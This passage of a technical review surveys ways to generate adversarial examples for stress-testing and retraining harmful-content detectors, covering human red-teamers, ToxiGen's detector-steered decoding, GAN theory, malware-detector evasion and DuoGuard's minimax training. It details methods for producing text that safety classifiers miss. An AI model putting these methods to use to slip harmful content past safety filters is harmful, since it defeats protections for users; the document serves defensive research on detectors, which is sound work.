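Sinha and colleagues checked 100 generated examples from each method on the reasoning task and found the wrong label on 22% of the controlled-exploration examples and 61% of the direct-imitation examples. Since the task has three labels, picking one at random would be wrong about 67% of the time. Training on the direct-imitation examples still raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points on the later rounds, which the researchers call surprising and do not explain. They did not measure the error rate for hate speech.

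The rate at which examples fooled the classifier was also a poor guide to which ones were useful for training. Among correctly labelled examples, those with replaced synonyms fooled the tested classifiers 94% to 98% of the time, more often than either kind of imitation, yet they made poor training data. The success rate can show how easily a detector fails, but a developer choosing data for retraining has to try each kind and test the retrained detector on attacks from another source.

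The Redwood team had doubted that a trained attacker would help at all. They reasoned that if the attacker and the detector are equally capable, the detector could learn to recognise any injury that the attacker can reliably write about. Their own attempt to train such an attacker had failed. Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose a generator no more capable than their classifier and still improved the classifier's reasoning accuracy, which counts against the claim that a trained attacker would not help at all. The label errors support a weaker version of the argument, because the generator often could not write an example that was both difficult and correctly labelled.

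Nobody attacked the classifiers after they were retrained. The later human attacks came from the original project, whose participants had been trying to fool other models. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would take longer to find new failures, which the Redwood researchers did measure.

### Language models that write from instructions

A language model can also write test cases from instructions and a few examples, without training on past attacks. O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 this way to improve a detector of harmful prompts. They gave GPT-3.5 harmful prompts that the detector had missed, and it wrote similar ones about other topics. A person labelled each new prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the detector on all the new prompts and added the ones it had missed to GPT-3.5's examples. GPT-3.5's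 weights never changed, so it could improve only through the examples added to its instructions.

The detector was Ada, a small OpenAI model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 150 hand-picked prompts, half harmful and half contentious but acceptable, which raised its accuracy on a test set from 44% to 80%. After five rounds of 50 new prompts each, its accuracy was 98.1%. GPT-4 scored 85% without fine-tuning.

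That comparison favors the small detector because O'Neill and colleagues selected the 100 test prompts in the same way as the first training prompts, and they describe the harmful ones as prompts that GPT-4 had failed to detect. The experiment also had no control in which the detector trained on 250 more hand-picked prompts, so the last 18 points may come as much from extra data as from the adversarial writer. Despite instructions to vary topic and style, the writer often produced a narrow range of prompts, and the researchers suspect that it kept repeating types that had worked before.

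In O'Neill and colleagues' loop, the writer learned of a failure only after finishing a prompt. To test detectors of hateful statements about 13 minority groups, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used a detector's score to guide the model word by word. Such detectors often treat the name of a group as a sign of hate, so they flag harmless statements about the group and miss hostile ones that contain no slurs, such as a stereotype phrased as a compliment.

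The researchers gave GPT-3 sets of example sentences, some hateful and some harmless, and had it continue in the same vein. They had started each set with a few human-written sentences and then added the best of GPT-3's own responses. This produced 274,186 statements, about half of them intended to be hateful, and 98.2% of the total contained no slurs or swear words. Most came from the examples alone. For 14,174 of them, the researchers used a method called ALICE, which ranks each possible next word w by

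score(w) = λ₁ log p(w) + λ₂ log q(w)

Here p(w) is the probability that GPT-3 gives to the word, and q(w) is the probability that the detector gives to the wrong label once the word is added. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 0.5, so the ranking depends on the product of the two probabilities. Suppose one word has p = 0.30 and q = 0.20, and another has p = 0.15 and q = 0.60. Their products are 0.06 and 0.09, so the second word ranks higher, although GPT-3 gives the first a higher probability. At each step, the program keeps the ten best partial sentences and extends them.

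To find hateful text that the detector missed, Hartvigsen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with hateful examples and steered its output towards the detector's "harmless" label. To find false alarms, they used harmless examples and steered towards "hateful". The examples are meant to preserve the meaning while the steering changes the wording, but the steering sometimes changes the meaning too, turning a hateful statement into a harmless one.

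People checked a sample of ToxiGen and agreed that 94.5% of the toxic statements were hate speech. Fine-tuning a detector on ToxiGen improved its results by 7% to 19% on three sets of human-written text, including the hate-speech collection that Sinha and colleagues used, even though GPT-3 was not trained on people's attacks on detectors. ALICE does not change GPT-3's weights and has to repeat the search for every statement, unlike a generator trained on the detector's mistakes.

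### Scoring novelty as well as success

A writer may achieve a high success rate by finding the same weakness many times. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, therefore asked whether a program could find kinds of harm missing from its starting material. They used toxic online comments and Perspective API, a free public service that scores comments for toxicity.

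The comments fell into five kinds: insults, threats, obscenity, identity attacks and sexually explicit remarks. The researchers held out one kind at a time and gave each method 25 comments that were not of that kind. An output met both goals if it belonged to the held-out kind and Perspective API failed to flag it. PaLM 2, a language model, classified the outputs by kind.

The table gives the range of results across the five kinds for three methods. Polyjuice uses GPT-2, an older language model, to rewrite a comment in set ways, such as negating it or rearranging phrases. In "discover and adapt", PaLM 2 names a type of toxicity, then rewrites the comment to fit it.

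| Method | Fooled the detector | Belonged to the held-out kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
| Polyjuice | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5% |
| Discover and adapt | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1–5% |

The methods with the highest success rates at fooling the detector stayed closest to known kinds of harm. In a separate comparison on identity attacks, PaLM 2 fooled the detector 57% of the time when it first explained why a comment was toxic and then disguised it, but none of the sampled outputs met both goals. In one of the successes of "discover and adapt", PaLM 2 turned a sneer about Hitler into a remark that the reader would like women to go back to the kitchen, which attacks a different group and contains no insulting word.

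The novelty scores are probably too high. Replacing words with synonyms rarely turns an insult into a threat, yet PaLM 2 labeled up to 34% of those outputs as containing a new kind of harm. Its labels matched human labels only 76% to 86% of the time, and the original labels may have missed some kinds of harm that were already present. The success rates are also accurate only if every rewritten comment was still toxic. In one published example, PaLM 2 removed a swear word and left an angry remark that many moderators would allow.

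Even a 5% rate could be useful to a developer, since a model can write thousands of comments cheaply. Someone would have to read about twenty outputs to find each new failure, so reading would be the main expense.

### How the writers compare

No experiment compared all three kinds of writer on the same detector. The figures below come from different tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison.

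| | People | Models that imitate human attacks | Models that write from instructions or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 13 to 44 minutes of paid work per failure (Ziegler and colleagues) | About 1,000 human attacks to begin with, then little per text (Sinha and colleagues) | A few dozen chosen examples per topic, then little per text (Hartvigsen and colleagues) |
| Diversity | Contractors reused simple tactics (Ziegler and colleagues) | Recombined phrases from earlier attacks (Sinha and colleagues) | At most about 5% of outputs both new and successful (Lal and colleagues) |
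| Correct labels | 40% at first and 70% later (Ziegler and colleagues) | 39% or 78%, depending on the method (Sinha and colleagues) | 94.5% of toxic statements (Hartvigsen and colleagues) |

People did not produce reliable labels either. A second group of contractors confirmed 40% of the tool-assisted rewrites as injurious before the writers received feedback, and 70% afterwards. ToxiGen's labels look much better partly because its task was easier. Having to get past a detector pushes writers towards borderline text, and most of ToxiGen's statements came from examples alone, without that requirement.

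The advantage of human writers also depends on who they are and what they are paid to do. Redwood's researchers used the same tool as the contractors but found blatant failures the contractors had missed, because the researchers tried different approaches. Professional red teamers would presumably do better than contractors who are paid to lower a score.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones follow instructions much better. In 2026, Kramár and colleagues had a language model produce narrative rewrites that exposed serious weaknesses in a modern prompt detector. However, the researchers chose the narrative form themselves, so the test gives little evidence of whether a model would have thought of it unprompted. They also did not give human writers the same task.

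It makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to pay people to look for unfamiliar kinds of failure and have a model write many variations on each. The budget also has to cover people who check the variations' labels.

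## What a generative adversarial network can and cannot produce

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a discriminator that trains alongside it. The discriminator classifies text only as real or generated, so fooling it is a different task from fooling a harmful-content detector.

### The objective and one round of training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, described the training as a game with a single score:

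min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real sample, z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the sample the generator makes from them. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that x is real. E is the average over real samples in the first term and over generated samples in the second. The score is high when D is close to 1 for real samples and close to 0 for generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the score and the generator to lower it.

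Goodfellow and colleagues generated images. For a generator of attack prompts, with a collection of known attacks as the real data, one round would run as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of known attacks and has the generator turn an equal number of random inputs into new prompts.
2. The discriminator scores both batches. The program changes the discriminator's weights slightly, so that known attacks score higher and generated prompts lower.
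3. The generator makes a fresh batch and the discriminator scores it. The program leaves the discriminator alone and changes the generator's weights slightly, so that its prompts score higher.

The program can repeat the first two steps several times before the third. Goodfellow and colleagues ran them once per round, which requires the least computation.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" also recommends training the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises generated samples, and log(1 − D) is then almost flat, so the generator gets little guidance. When D is 0.01, maximising log D gives the generator a gradient 99 times as large, and both goals lead to the same end point.

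### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the generator stops changing. Let p_data(x) be the probability of a text x in the real data, and p_g(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The text then contributes this amount to the score:

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

An ideal discriminator can choose D(x) separately for every text. The contribution peaks where its derivative is zero, which means p_data(x) / D(x) = p_g(x) / (1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives

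D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If a text has a probability of 0.02 in the real data and 0.06 from the generator, D* is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25. This is the correct probability that a copy of the text is real, because one in four copies would be real in an equal mix of real and generated texts. Any other value scores worse. The text contributes −0.045 to the score when D is 0.25, but −0.052 when D is 0.1 and −0.055 when D is 0.5.

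Goodfellow and colleagues then put D* back into the objective and found that the generator's score becomes

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when it produces every text exactly as often as that text occurs in the real data. The optimal discriminator D* then outputs 0.5 for every text, so it can only guess whether a text is real or generated.

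The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof assumes training can change the two functions directly. In practice, training changes the weights of neural networks, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees of reaching the optimum do not hold for these networks. A real GAN may therefore fail to reach the optimum.

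### Why known attacks lead to more known attacks

Even a GAN that reached the optimum would be of limited use for finding new weaknesses. Suppose a developer has collected three kinds of attack, and the generator currently produces those three plus a fourth. The table shows the score an ideal discriminator would give each kind.

| Kind of attack | Share of the collection | Share of the generator's output | D* |
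|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Euphemism | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Misspelling | 10% | 30% | 0.25 |
| New kind | 0% | 10% | 0.00 |

If the generator produces a kind of attack that is absent from the training collection, the discriminator gives it the lowest possible score, because it must have come from the generator. Training therefore pushes the generator away from new kinds of attack, even those the harmful-content detector always misses, since the detector is not part of the training objective. If the collection is 60% role-play, 30% euphemisms and 10% misspellings, the generator produces the same mix at the optimum. It can still write new examples of each kind, which helps a developer who has only a few, but it adds no new kind of threat.

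A developer who wants new kinds has to reward the generator for fooling the detector as well. If s(x) is the detector's harm score, the generator could be rewarded with

log D(x) + λ log(1 − s(x))

where λ sets the weight of the second part. With λ = 1, the ranking depends on the product of D(x) and 1 − s(x). A role-play prompt with D = 0.67 that the detector scores at 0.95 gets 0.03. A misspelt prompt with D = 0.25 that the detector scores at 0.40 gets 0.15, so training now favours the misspelling.

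The second reward can't make the generator produce a kind of attack for which D is exactly zero. A real discriminator rarely gives an exact zero, but it can still score unfamiliar attacks very low. The developer can respond by raising λ, or by training the discriminator on a much broader collection of text so that it penalises unnatural writing but not unfamiliar attacks. Either change allows the generated prompts to resemble known attacks less closely, and that resemblance is the main reason to expect them to be harmful.

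### Where the detector fits

A GAN has two models and a stress test adds a detector, which can take any of three roles.

When the detector serves as the discriminator, the real data are harmless texts, the generator is trained to produce texts that pass for harmless, and the detector is trained to flag the generated texts. This requires one fewer model, but it labels every generated text as harmful. As the generator improves, its texts come to resemble the harmless ones, and at the optimum they are ordinary harmless texts. A detector that trains on them as examples of harm will learn to raise false alarms.

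**The detector is a third model, separate from the generator and discriminator.** The discriminator only checks whether texts look real. The tester runs the detector on the generated texts or uses its score as a second reward for the generator. *Fence* (2026) also separates these two judgements, although its generator and discriminator are language models that exchange written feedback.

A tester who sees only a detector's verdicts can train a substitute network to reproduce them, then use the substitute's gradient to train the generator. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) used such a substitute against six malware detectors, whose detection rates fell from over 92% to at most 0.2% when all the models shared the same training data. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) also uses a substitute and adds another detector beside it. These systems depart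 from the original GAN objective because the substitute, which takes the discriminator's place, learns to copy another classifier.

If the detector is the discriminator, the generator has trained against it directly, so a high success rate shows only that this training worked. Testing the generated attacks on a third model that had no part in the training gives a fairer estimate of whether they would also fool other detectors.

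### Sampling a word blocks the gradient

The third step of a training round needs a gradient that runs from the discriminator's score back through the generated sample to the generator's weights. This gradient exists for images because a slight change in the weights slightly changes the colour of each pixel, which changes the score.

A text generator calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the probability of "dog" from 0.60 to 0.61. With the same random draw, the generator will almost always pick the same token as before, so the text and its score stay the same and the gradient is zero. In the rare cases where the token does change, the score jumps and has no gradient at that point.

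In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, Alsmadi (2021) groups the solutions into two types. One treats writing as a series of decisions that earn a reward, and the other replaces the chosen word with a smooth approximation.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, took the first approach. Their generator writes a complete text, and the discriminator's estimate that the text is real becomes the reward. The program then makes well-rewarded choices more likely, a method known as policy gradient. For a text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the update follows

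Σₜ Q(yₜ) ∇ log G(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here ∇ log G is the direction to change the generator's weights to make it more likely to pick the token yₜ after the preceding tokens, and Q(yₜ) is the expected reward for that choice. This method differentiates the probability of the chosen token, which changes smoothly, so it doesn't need to differentiate the choice itself.

The discriminator can score only complete texts, so Yu and colleagues estimate Q for an unfinished one by having the generator complete it several times and averaging the scores. If four completions after one word score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, that word has an estimated Q of 0.75. If the completions after another word average 0.2, the program reinforces the first word much more strongly. The estimates require a lot of computation. With 16 completions at each position, the discriminator must score 305 texts for one 20-token text, including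 the original. The estimates are also noisy, which Alsmadi lists as a general difficulty of the approach.

Yu and colleagues first trained the generator to predict the next token in real text, and then alternated between updating the generator and the discriminator.

Policy gradient has a practical advantage for stress tests because it needs only a number for each finished text. A tester can therefore use any detector's score as the reward without access to the detector's weights.

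The second approach keeps the gradient but gives up real words during training. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, start from the score hᵢ that the generator gives each possible token i. Adding a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the generator's probabilities. They replace the pick with a blend, in which token i has the share

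yᵢ = exp((hᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((hⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the formula mixes the tokens. If three tokens have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at τ = 5, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the first token's share is more than 0.9999, which is almost the same as choosing that token alone. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato lowered τ from 5 to 1 over the first half of training to give the generator smooth guidance early on and more realistic output later.

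Kusner and Hernández-Lobato tested the method on 5,000 arithmetic expressions of at most 12 characters, such as "x+x−x/x". Some generated strings closely resembled the training data, but many were not valid expressions. They presented the result as a proof of concept, and these expressions are far simpler than a readable threat or a disguised request. The method is also harder to combine with an existing detector, because the tester needs the detector's weights and has to feed it blends of tokens, which it never receives in use.

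### Mode collapse

A generator can raise its score without covering the full range of the real data. In the table of attack kinds above, the generator's output has an average D of 0.43. If the generator produced only role-play and the discriminator didn't change, the average would rise to 0.67. An update based only on the current discriminator therefore favours dropping the other three kinds.

The discriminator then adapts. Its ideal score for role-play falls to 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.38, while its score for euphemisms rises to 1 because the generator no longer produces any. The generator may then switch to euphemisms, and this cycle can repeat without the generator ever producing all the kinds at once. This failure, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output, is called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in the original paper and advised against training the generator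 for long without updating the discriminator.

*Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) notes that training stalls if either the generator or the discriminator becomes much better than the other, and that collapse can happen even when the two learn at a similar pace.

In a stress test, a collapsed generator can reach a high attack success rate by exploiting a single weakness in the detector. Adding a reward for fooling the detector can make collapse more likely, because the generator then gets the most reward for exploiting the easiest weakness.

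### Ordinary training produced better text

Researchers usually train text generators by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model's weights to make each actual next token in real text more probable. This requires no sampling, so the gradient is never blocked. Researchers turned to GANs partly because a model trained this way learns from real text but has to continue its own output when it writes, so early mistakes might accumulate.

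In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) tested whether GANs improved on likelihood-trained models. They argued that many earlier papers had measured only the quality of individual sentences, which a generator can improve by becoming repetitive. Lowering the sampling temperature, a setting used during text generation, has the same effect on any likelihood-trained model. The model favours the most probable words and produces cleaner but less varied text.

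One common test used artificial data from a known model, so researchers could measure exactly how plausible each generated text was. Lower scores are better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best GAN in the comparison scored 6.91. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1, so the GANs appeared better. At a temperature of 0.4, however, the same model scored 5.50. Near zero it scored 4.58, the best result, but at that temperature it writes the same text repeatedly.

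Caccia and colleagues therefore measured quality and diversity together. The table shows some of their results on news sentences. BLEU is roughly the share of a generated sentence's short word sequences that also occur in real news, so higher is better. Self-BLEU is the same measure, computed against the generator's other sentences, so a high value means repetition.

| Source of the sentences | BLEU (up to five words) | Self-BLEU (up to five words) |
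|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

TextGAN had almost completely collapsed. The likelihood-trained model beat LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN repeated itself less than either but wrote much less plausible sentences, so one pair of scores per model is not enough to rank it against the likelihood-trained model. Caccia and colleagues therefore compared the models across a range of temperatures. On the news data, likelihood training gave better quality than the GANs at every level of diversity. On the artificial data, one GAN variant matched likelihood training but was much more complicated to train.

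The researchers tuned their GAN more than the likelihood-trained model, so tuning did not bias the comparison towards likelihood training. They built the GAN from the best published ideas and tried 300 settings for it on each dataset, compared with 50 for the likelihood-trained model. The best GAN settings combined long likelihood training with very small GAN updates afterwards, so the GAN stage seems to have contributed little. Diversity dropped sharply as soon as that stage began.

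BLEU is a crude measure. Caccia and colleagues themselves showed that a model tuned to match the BLEU score of real news still wrote incoherent sentences. However, they reached the same conclusion with BLEU as with measures based on separate language models.

*InitialGAN* (2022) later reported a text GAN that outperformed likelihood training without pretraining, and claimed to be the first to do so. It also describes slow training as a serious limitation, because the generator must generate text one token at a time throughout training. Likelihood training can process all the tokens of a real text in parallel, which makes very large datasets practical.

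These experiments show that a GAN is a poor way to get realistic and varied text. Because none of them included a harmful-content detector, they are not evidence against rewarding a generator for a detector's mistakes. A developer can add that reward to a language model that already writes well.

### The precedent from computer security

Security researchers used GANs to test and retrain detectors before anyone built detectors for chatbots. *DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016) concerns the domain names that malicious software uses to contact its operators. Many of these programs generate hundreds or thousands of new names a day. The operator needs to register only one of them, so the defender has to block them all. A detector can help by recognising machine-made names from their spelling.

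Anderson and colleagues used one million popular domain names as the real data and the detector as the discriminator. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a name into a list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The compressing half became most of the detector, and the rebuilding half became most of the generator. They froze both halves and added one new layer to each, so the GAN had to train only those two layers. To discourage mode collapse, they trained the detector on generated names from earlier rounds as well as the current one, so the generator could not evade it by returning to the kinds of names it had produced before.

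They then tested the names on a third model, not used in this training. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it relied on hand-chosen features such as the ratio of vowels to consonants. The names became harder for it to recognise over three rounds, with little change after that. When trained on examples from ten existing families of malicious names and from the GAN, the random forest detected 85% to 100% of new names from each existing family but only 48% of those from the GAN.

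Anderson and colleagues then tested the more important question of whether the generated names would help a detector recognise threats it had never seen. They left one family at a time out of the training data and measured recall on that family, training the detector with and without 10,000 GAN names. In both cases, they set the threshold to allow 1% false positives.

| Family left out of training | Recall without GAN names | Recall with GAN names |
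|---|---|---|
| corebot | 97% | 97% |
| dircrypt | 95% | 93% |
| qakbot | 94% | 94% |
| ramnit | 94% | 94% |
| lockyv2 | 87% | 84% |
| cryptolocker | 87% | 88% |
| simda | 75% | 79% |
| krakenv2 | 72% | 76% |
| pykspa | 67% | 71% |
| ramdo | 54% | 54% |

Recall rose for four families, fell for two and stayed the same for four, for an average gain of less than one percentage point. Three of the families with low initial recall improved by four points each, but the family with the lowest did not improve. Anderson and colleagues gave no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

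Unlike harmful text, their generated names needed no labeling, because any name the generator invented counted as malicious. The researchers still warned that using these names carelessly in training could raise the false positive rate, since they were so close to real ones.

In work on network intrusions, *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) altered only the features of attack traffic that the attack did not need to work, so the altered records kept their attack label. No comparable rule separates the harmful part of a sentence from the rest.

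Other security researchers use GANs for a less demanding task, which is to generate extra examples of rare types of attack so that a detector has enough of them to train on. *A Survey on the Application of Generative Adversarial Networks in Cybersecurity* (Arifin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes several such systems. The GAN objective suits this task well because the developer wants more examples of a known pattern.

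### GANs and language-model safeguards

Strict GANs for detectors of harmful language-model output appear to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest case is *CAVGAN* (2025), which trains a generator against a discriminator of harmful prompts. The generator alters the language model's internal representations of those prompts and produces no text. The paper gives no direct evidence about detectors that take text as input, or about detectors that check a model's replies.

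In *A Novel Black-Box Evaluation Method for Large Language Models*, Truong, Hoang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a text GAN, J-SeqGAN, until it collapsed and produced repetitive output. They used this output to test language models' own safeguards rather than a separate detector.

More often, developers borrow the idea of two competing models and drop the original objective. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, takes "inspiration" from GANs, but its discriminator looks for safety violations in prompts rather than telling real text from generated text. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof does not apply to such a GAN-inspired loop, so there is no theoretical reason to expect its generator to reproduce the known attacks or the two models to settle at any particular point.

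## Training a generator on the detector's mistakes

A developer can train the generator by using the detector's loss as the reward. The developer prompts the generator for a text with a particular label, "harmful" or "harmless", and then computes the detector's loss, which is −log of the probability that the detector assigns to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so the generator shifts towards texts with a high loss. The developer then retrains the detector on the texts it misclassified, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the original GAN objective, this reward does not penalise a text for differing from known attacks.

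### An earlier loop for machine-written text

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, built a loop of this kind for a different task, telling machine-written text from human writing. Their generator paraphrases machine-written passages, and its reward is the probability the detector assigns to the paraphrase being human-written. The detector trains on human-written passages, the original machine-written ones and the paraphrases. An extra term in the generator's objective favours varied output.

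The researchers tested the finished detector on text from eight language models. The table gives areas under the curve, where random guessing again scores 0.5.

| Machine-written text in the test | RADAR | Best of six earlier detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Not paraphrased | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Paraphrased by RADAR's own generator | 0.922 | 0.820 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.857 | 0.651 |

RADAR was also robust to paraphrases from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training, although RADAR scored lower on these than on paraphrases from the generator it was trained against. On unparaphrased text, it did somewhat worse than the best earlier detector.

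This task avoids the problem of label preservation, because a paraphrase of a machine-written passage is still machine-written, whatever it says.

### How DuoGuard trains its two models

DuoGuard is a small detector of harmful text in English, French, German and Spanish. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained it against a generator, mainly because labelled examples in languages other than English are scarce. The detector is a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with its last layer replaced by a classification layer. The generator is an 8-billion-parameter language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

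The process starts from about 2.06 million labelled texts from public collections, 81% of them in English. The researchers included harmless medical and legal questions so that the detector would not treat every sensitive word as a sign of harm. For the same reason, they removed many of the posts about suicide that contained the words "kill" or "suicide". This seed data includes both prompts and replies, but the generator writes only prompts, so the adversarial part of the training applies only to detecting harmful prompts.

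One round has four steps:

1. For each seed text, the generator writes eight new prompts in the target language on the same subject. One instruction asks for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, and the program uses whichever matches the seed's label.
2. The detector classifies the new prompts. Each prompt inherits the label of its seed, so a verdict that differs from the seed's label counts as a mistake.
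3. The researchers add the misclassified prompts to the training data and retrain the detector from scratch on the enlarged set.
4. They train the generator to write more prompts like the ones that fooled the detector.

An automated check also discards new prompts that appear to be mislabeled. The researchers estimate that writing the new prompts takes about 48 hours per round on high-end hardware, training the generator takes 16 hours, and retraining the detector takes 10.

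For the fourth step, Deng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs. Each pair contains a prompt a that fooled the detector and a prompt b, written from the same seed, that did not. Training increases the quantity

β log [p_φ(a) / p_ref(a)] − β log [p_φ(b) / p_ref(b)]

Here p_φ is the probability of a prompt under the generator being trained, and p_ref is its probability under the reference, a frozen copy of the original generator. If training makes a 50% more likely than under the reference and b 20% less likely, the quantity rises from zero to 0.63β. The program can compute the pairs before training, so DPO needs less compute and is more stable than methods that have to generate and score new text throughout training.

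### The generator's best response

Deng and colleagues analyse the loop as a game with a single score, which the detector's training lowers and the generator's training raises:

min_θ max_φ E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β KL(p_φ, p_ref)

The first term is the detector's average loss on the generator's texts, where x̃ is a new text, y is the label of its seed, and p_θ is the probability the detector gives to that label. The second term is a penalty, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from the reference and β sets the penalty's size.

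For a fixed detector, the generator that maximises this score has the form

p_φ(x̃) ∝ p_ref(x̃) × exp(loss(x̃) / β)

The new probability of a text is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the detector's loss, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for a generator that can write only three texts, with β = 1.

| Text | Reference probability | Detector's loss | Reference × exp(loss) | New probability |
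|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.99 | 0.66 |

The detector gives a probability of only 0.1 to the correct label for text C. The generator now writes C about two-thirds of the time, up from one-fifth, and the detector's average loss rises from 0.66 to 1.61.

The result depends heavily on β. With β = 10, the probability of C would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. With β = 0.01, the value in the DuoGuard experiments, the formula would give C nearly all the probability, which is mode collapse. The real generator probably stayed much closer to the reference, because the researchers trained it for only one pass per round at a very low learning rate. Their pairs also recorded only whether a prompt had fooled the detector, not the size of the loss.

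The update can only shift probability among texts that the reference model might already write, so a text with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however large the detector's loss on it. Rare texts gain little in absolute terms. If a fourth text had a reference probability of one in a billion and the same loss as C, its new probability would be about three in a billion. A developer who suspects that the reference model never writes a certain kind of attack therefore has to supply examples of it or choose another model.

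### What the convergence theorem assumes

Deng and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can improve its score by changing only its own strategy. They also prove that, for a suitable β, alternating updates converge to it. They write that the detector at this equilibrium performs as well as it can on all possible harmful inputs, but their assumptions make this result much weaker than it sounds.

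Like the original GAN proof, this one treats the probabilities as directly adjustable. It also assumes a finite set of texts, each of which the generator produces with at least some minimum probability α, and a detector that never gives either label a probability below some minimum γ. The updates are then certain to converge if

4 / (α β δ γ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1

where δ is a lower bound on the sum in the generator's formula before rescaling. That sum is never less than 1, so δ can be set to 1.

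In the three-text example, α cannot exceed one-third, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. The minimum γ cannot exceed 0.095, the probability the detector gives the wrong label for text A. The condition then requires β to be about 130 or more. With β = 130, the probability of text C would rise only from 0.200 to 0.203, so the theorem covers the example only if the generator hardly changes. With a million possible texts, β would have to exceed 40 million, whereas the experiments used β = 0.01. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the real training may still have stabilized, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

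The labels are a separate problem because, in the theorem, each new text keeps its seed's label even if the generator has changed whether the text is harmful. Suppose the generator sometimes turns harmful seeds into a harmless question, and writes the same question from harmless seeds three times as often. The detector that minimises its average loss gives this question a 25% probability of harm, because a quarter of its copies are labelled "harmful". If most copies came from harmful seeds, the detector at equilibrium would flag this harmless question. It would also let a harmful question through if most copies of it came from harmless seeds.

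Even with perfect labels, an equilibrium gives little evidence about how the detector handles attacks that the generator does not write. At equilibrium, an ideal detector would do equally well on every text the generator can produce, so no text would earn more reward than another. The generator could then improve only by reducing its penalty, and it would do this best by returning to the reference, which is the original, untrained generator. The detector would handle everything this generator writes, but a person could still find harmful requests outside that set. A real detector with limited capacity could also have a low average loss while failing on texts that the generator rarely writes.

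The experiments also differ from the game in what the detector trains on. It trains on the seed data plus the mistakes from every round so far, while the theorem assumes it trains on the generator's current output. DuoGuard therefore has to be judged on its measured results rather than on the theorem.

### DuoGuard's results

Deng and colleagues tested DuoGuard on six public test sets. The table compares its F1 scores, out of 100, with those of Llama Guard 3 8B, a detector with 16 times as many parameters. Four of the sets were only in English, so the researchers translated them for the German results.

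| Test set | DuoGuard, English | Llama Guard 3, English | DuoGuard, German | Llama Guard 3, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 82.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 78.5 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | 87.3 | 50.2 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | 60.4 | 37.8 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 61.3 |

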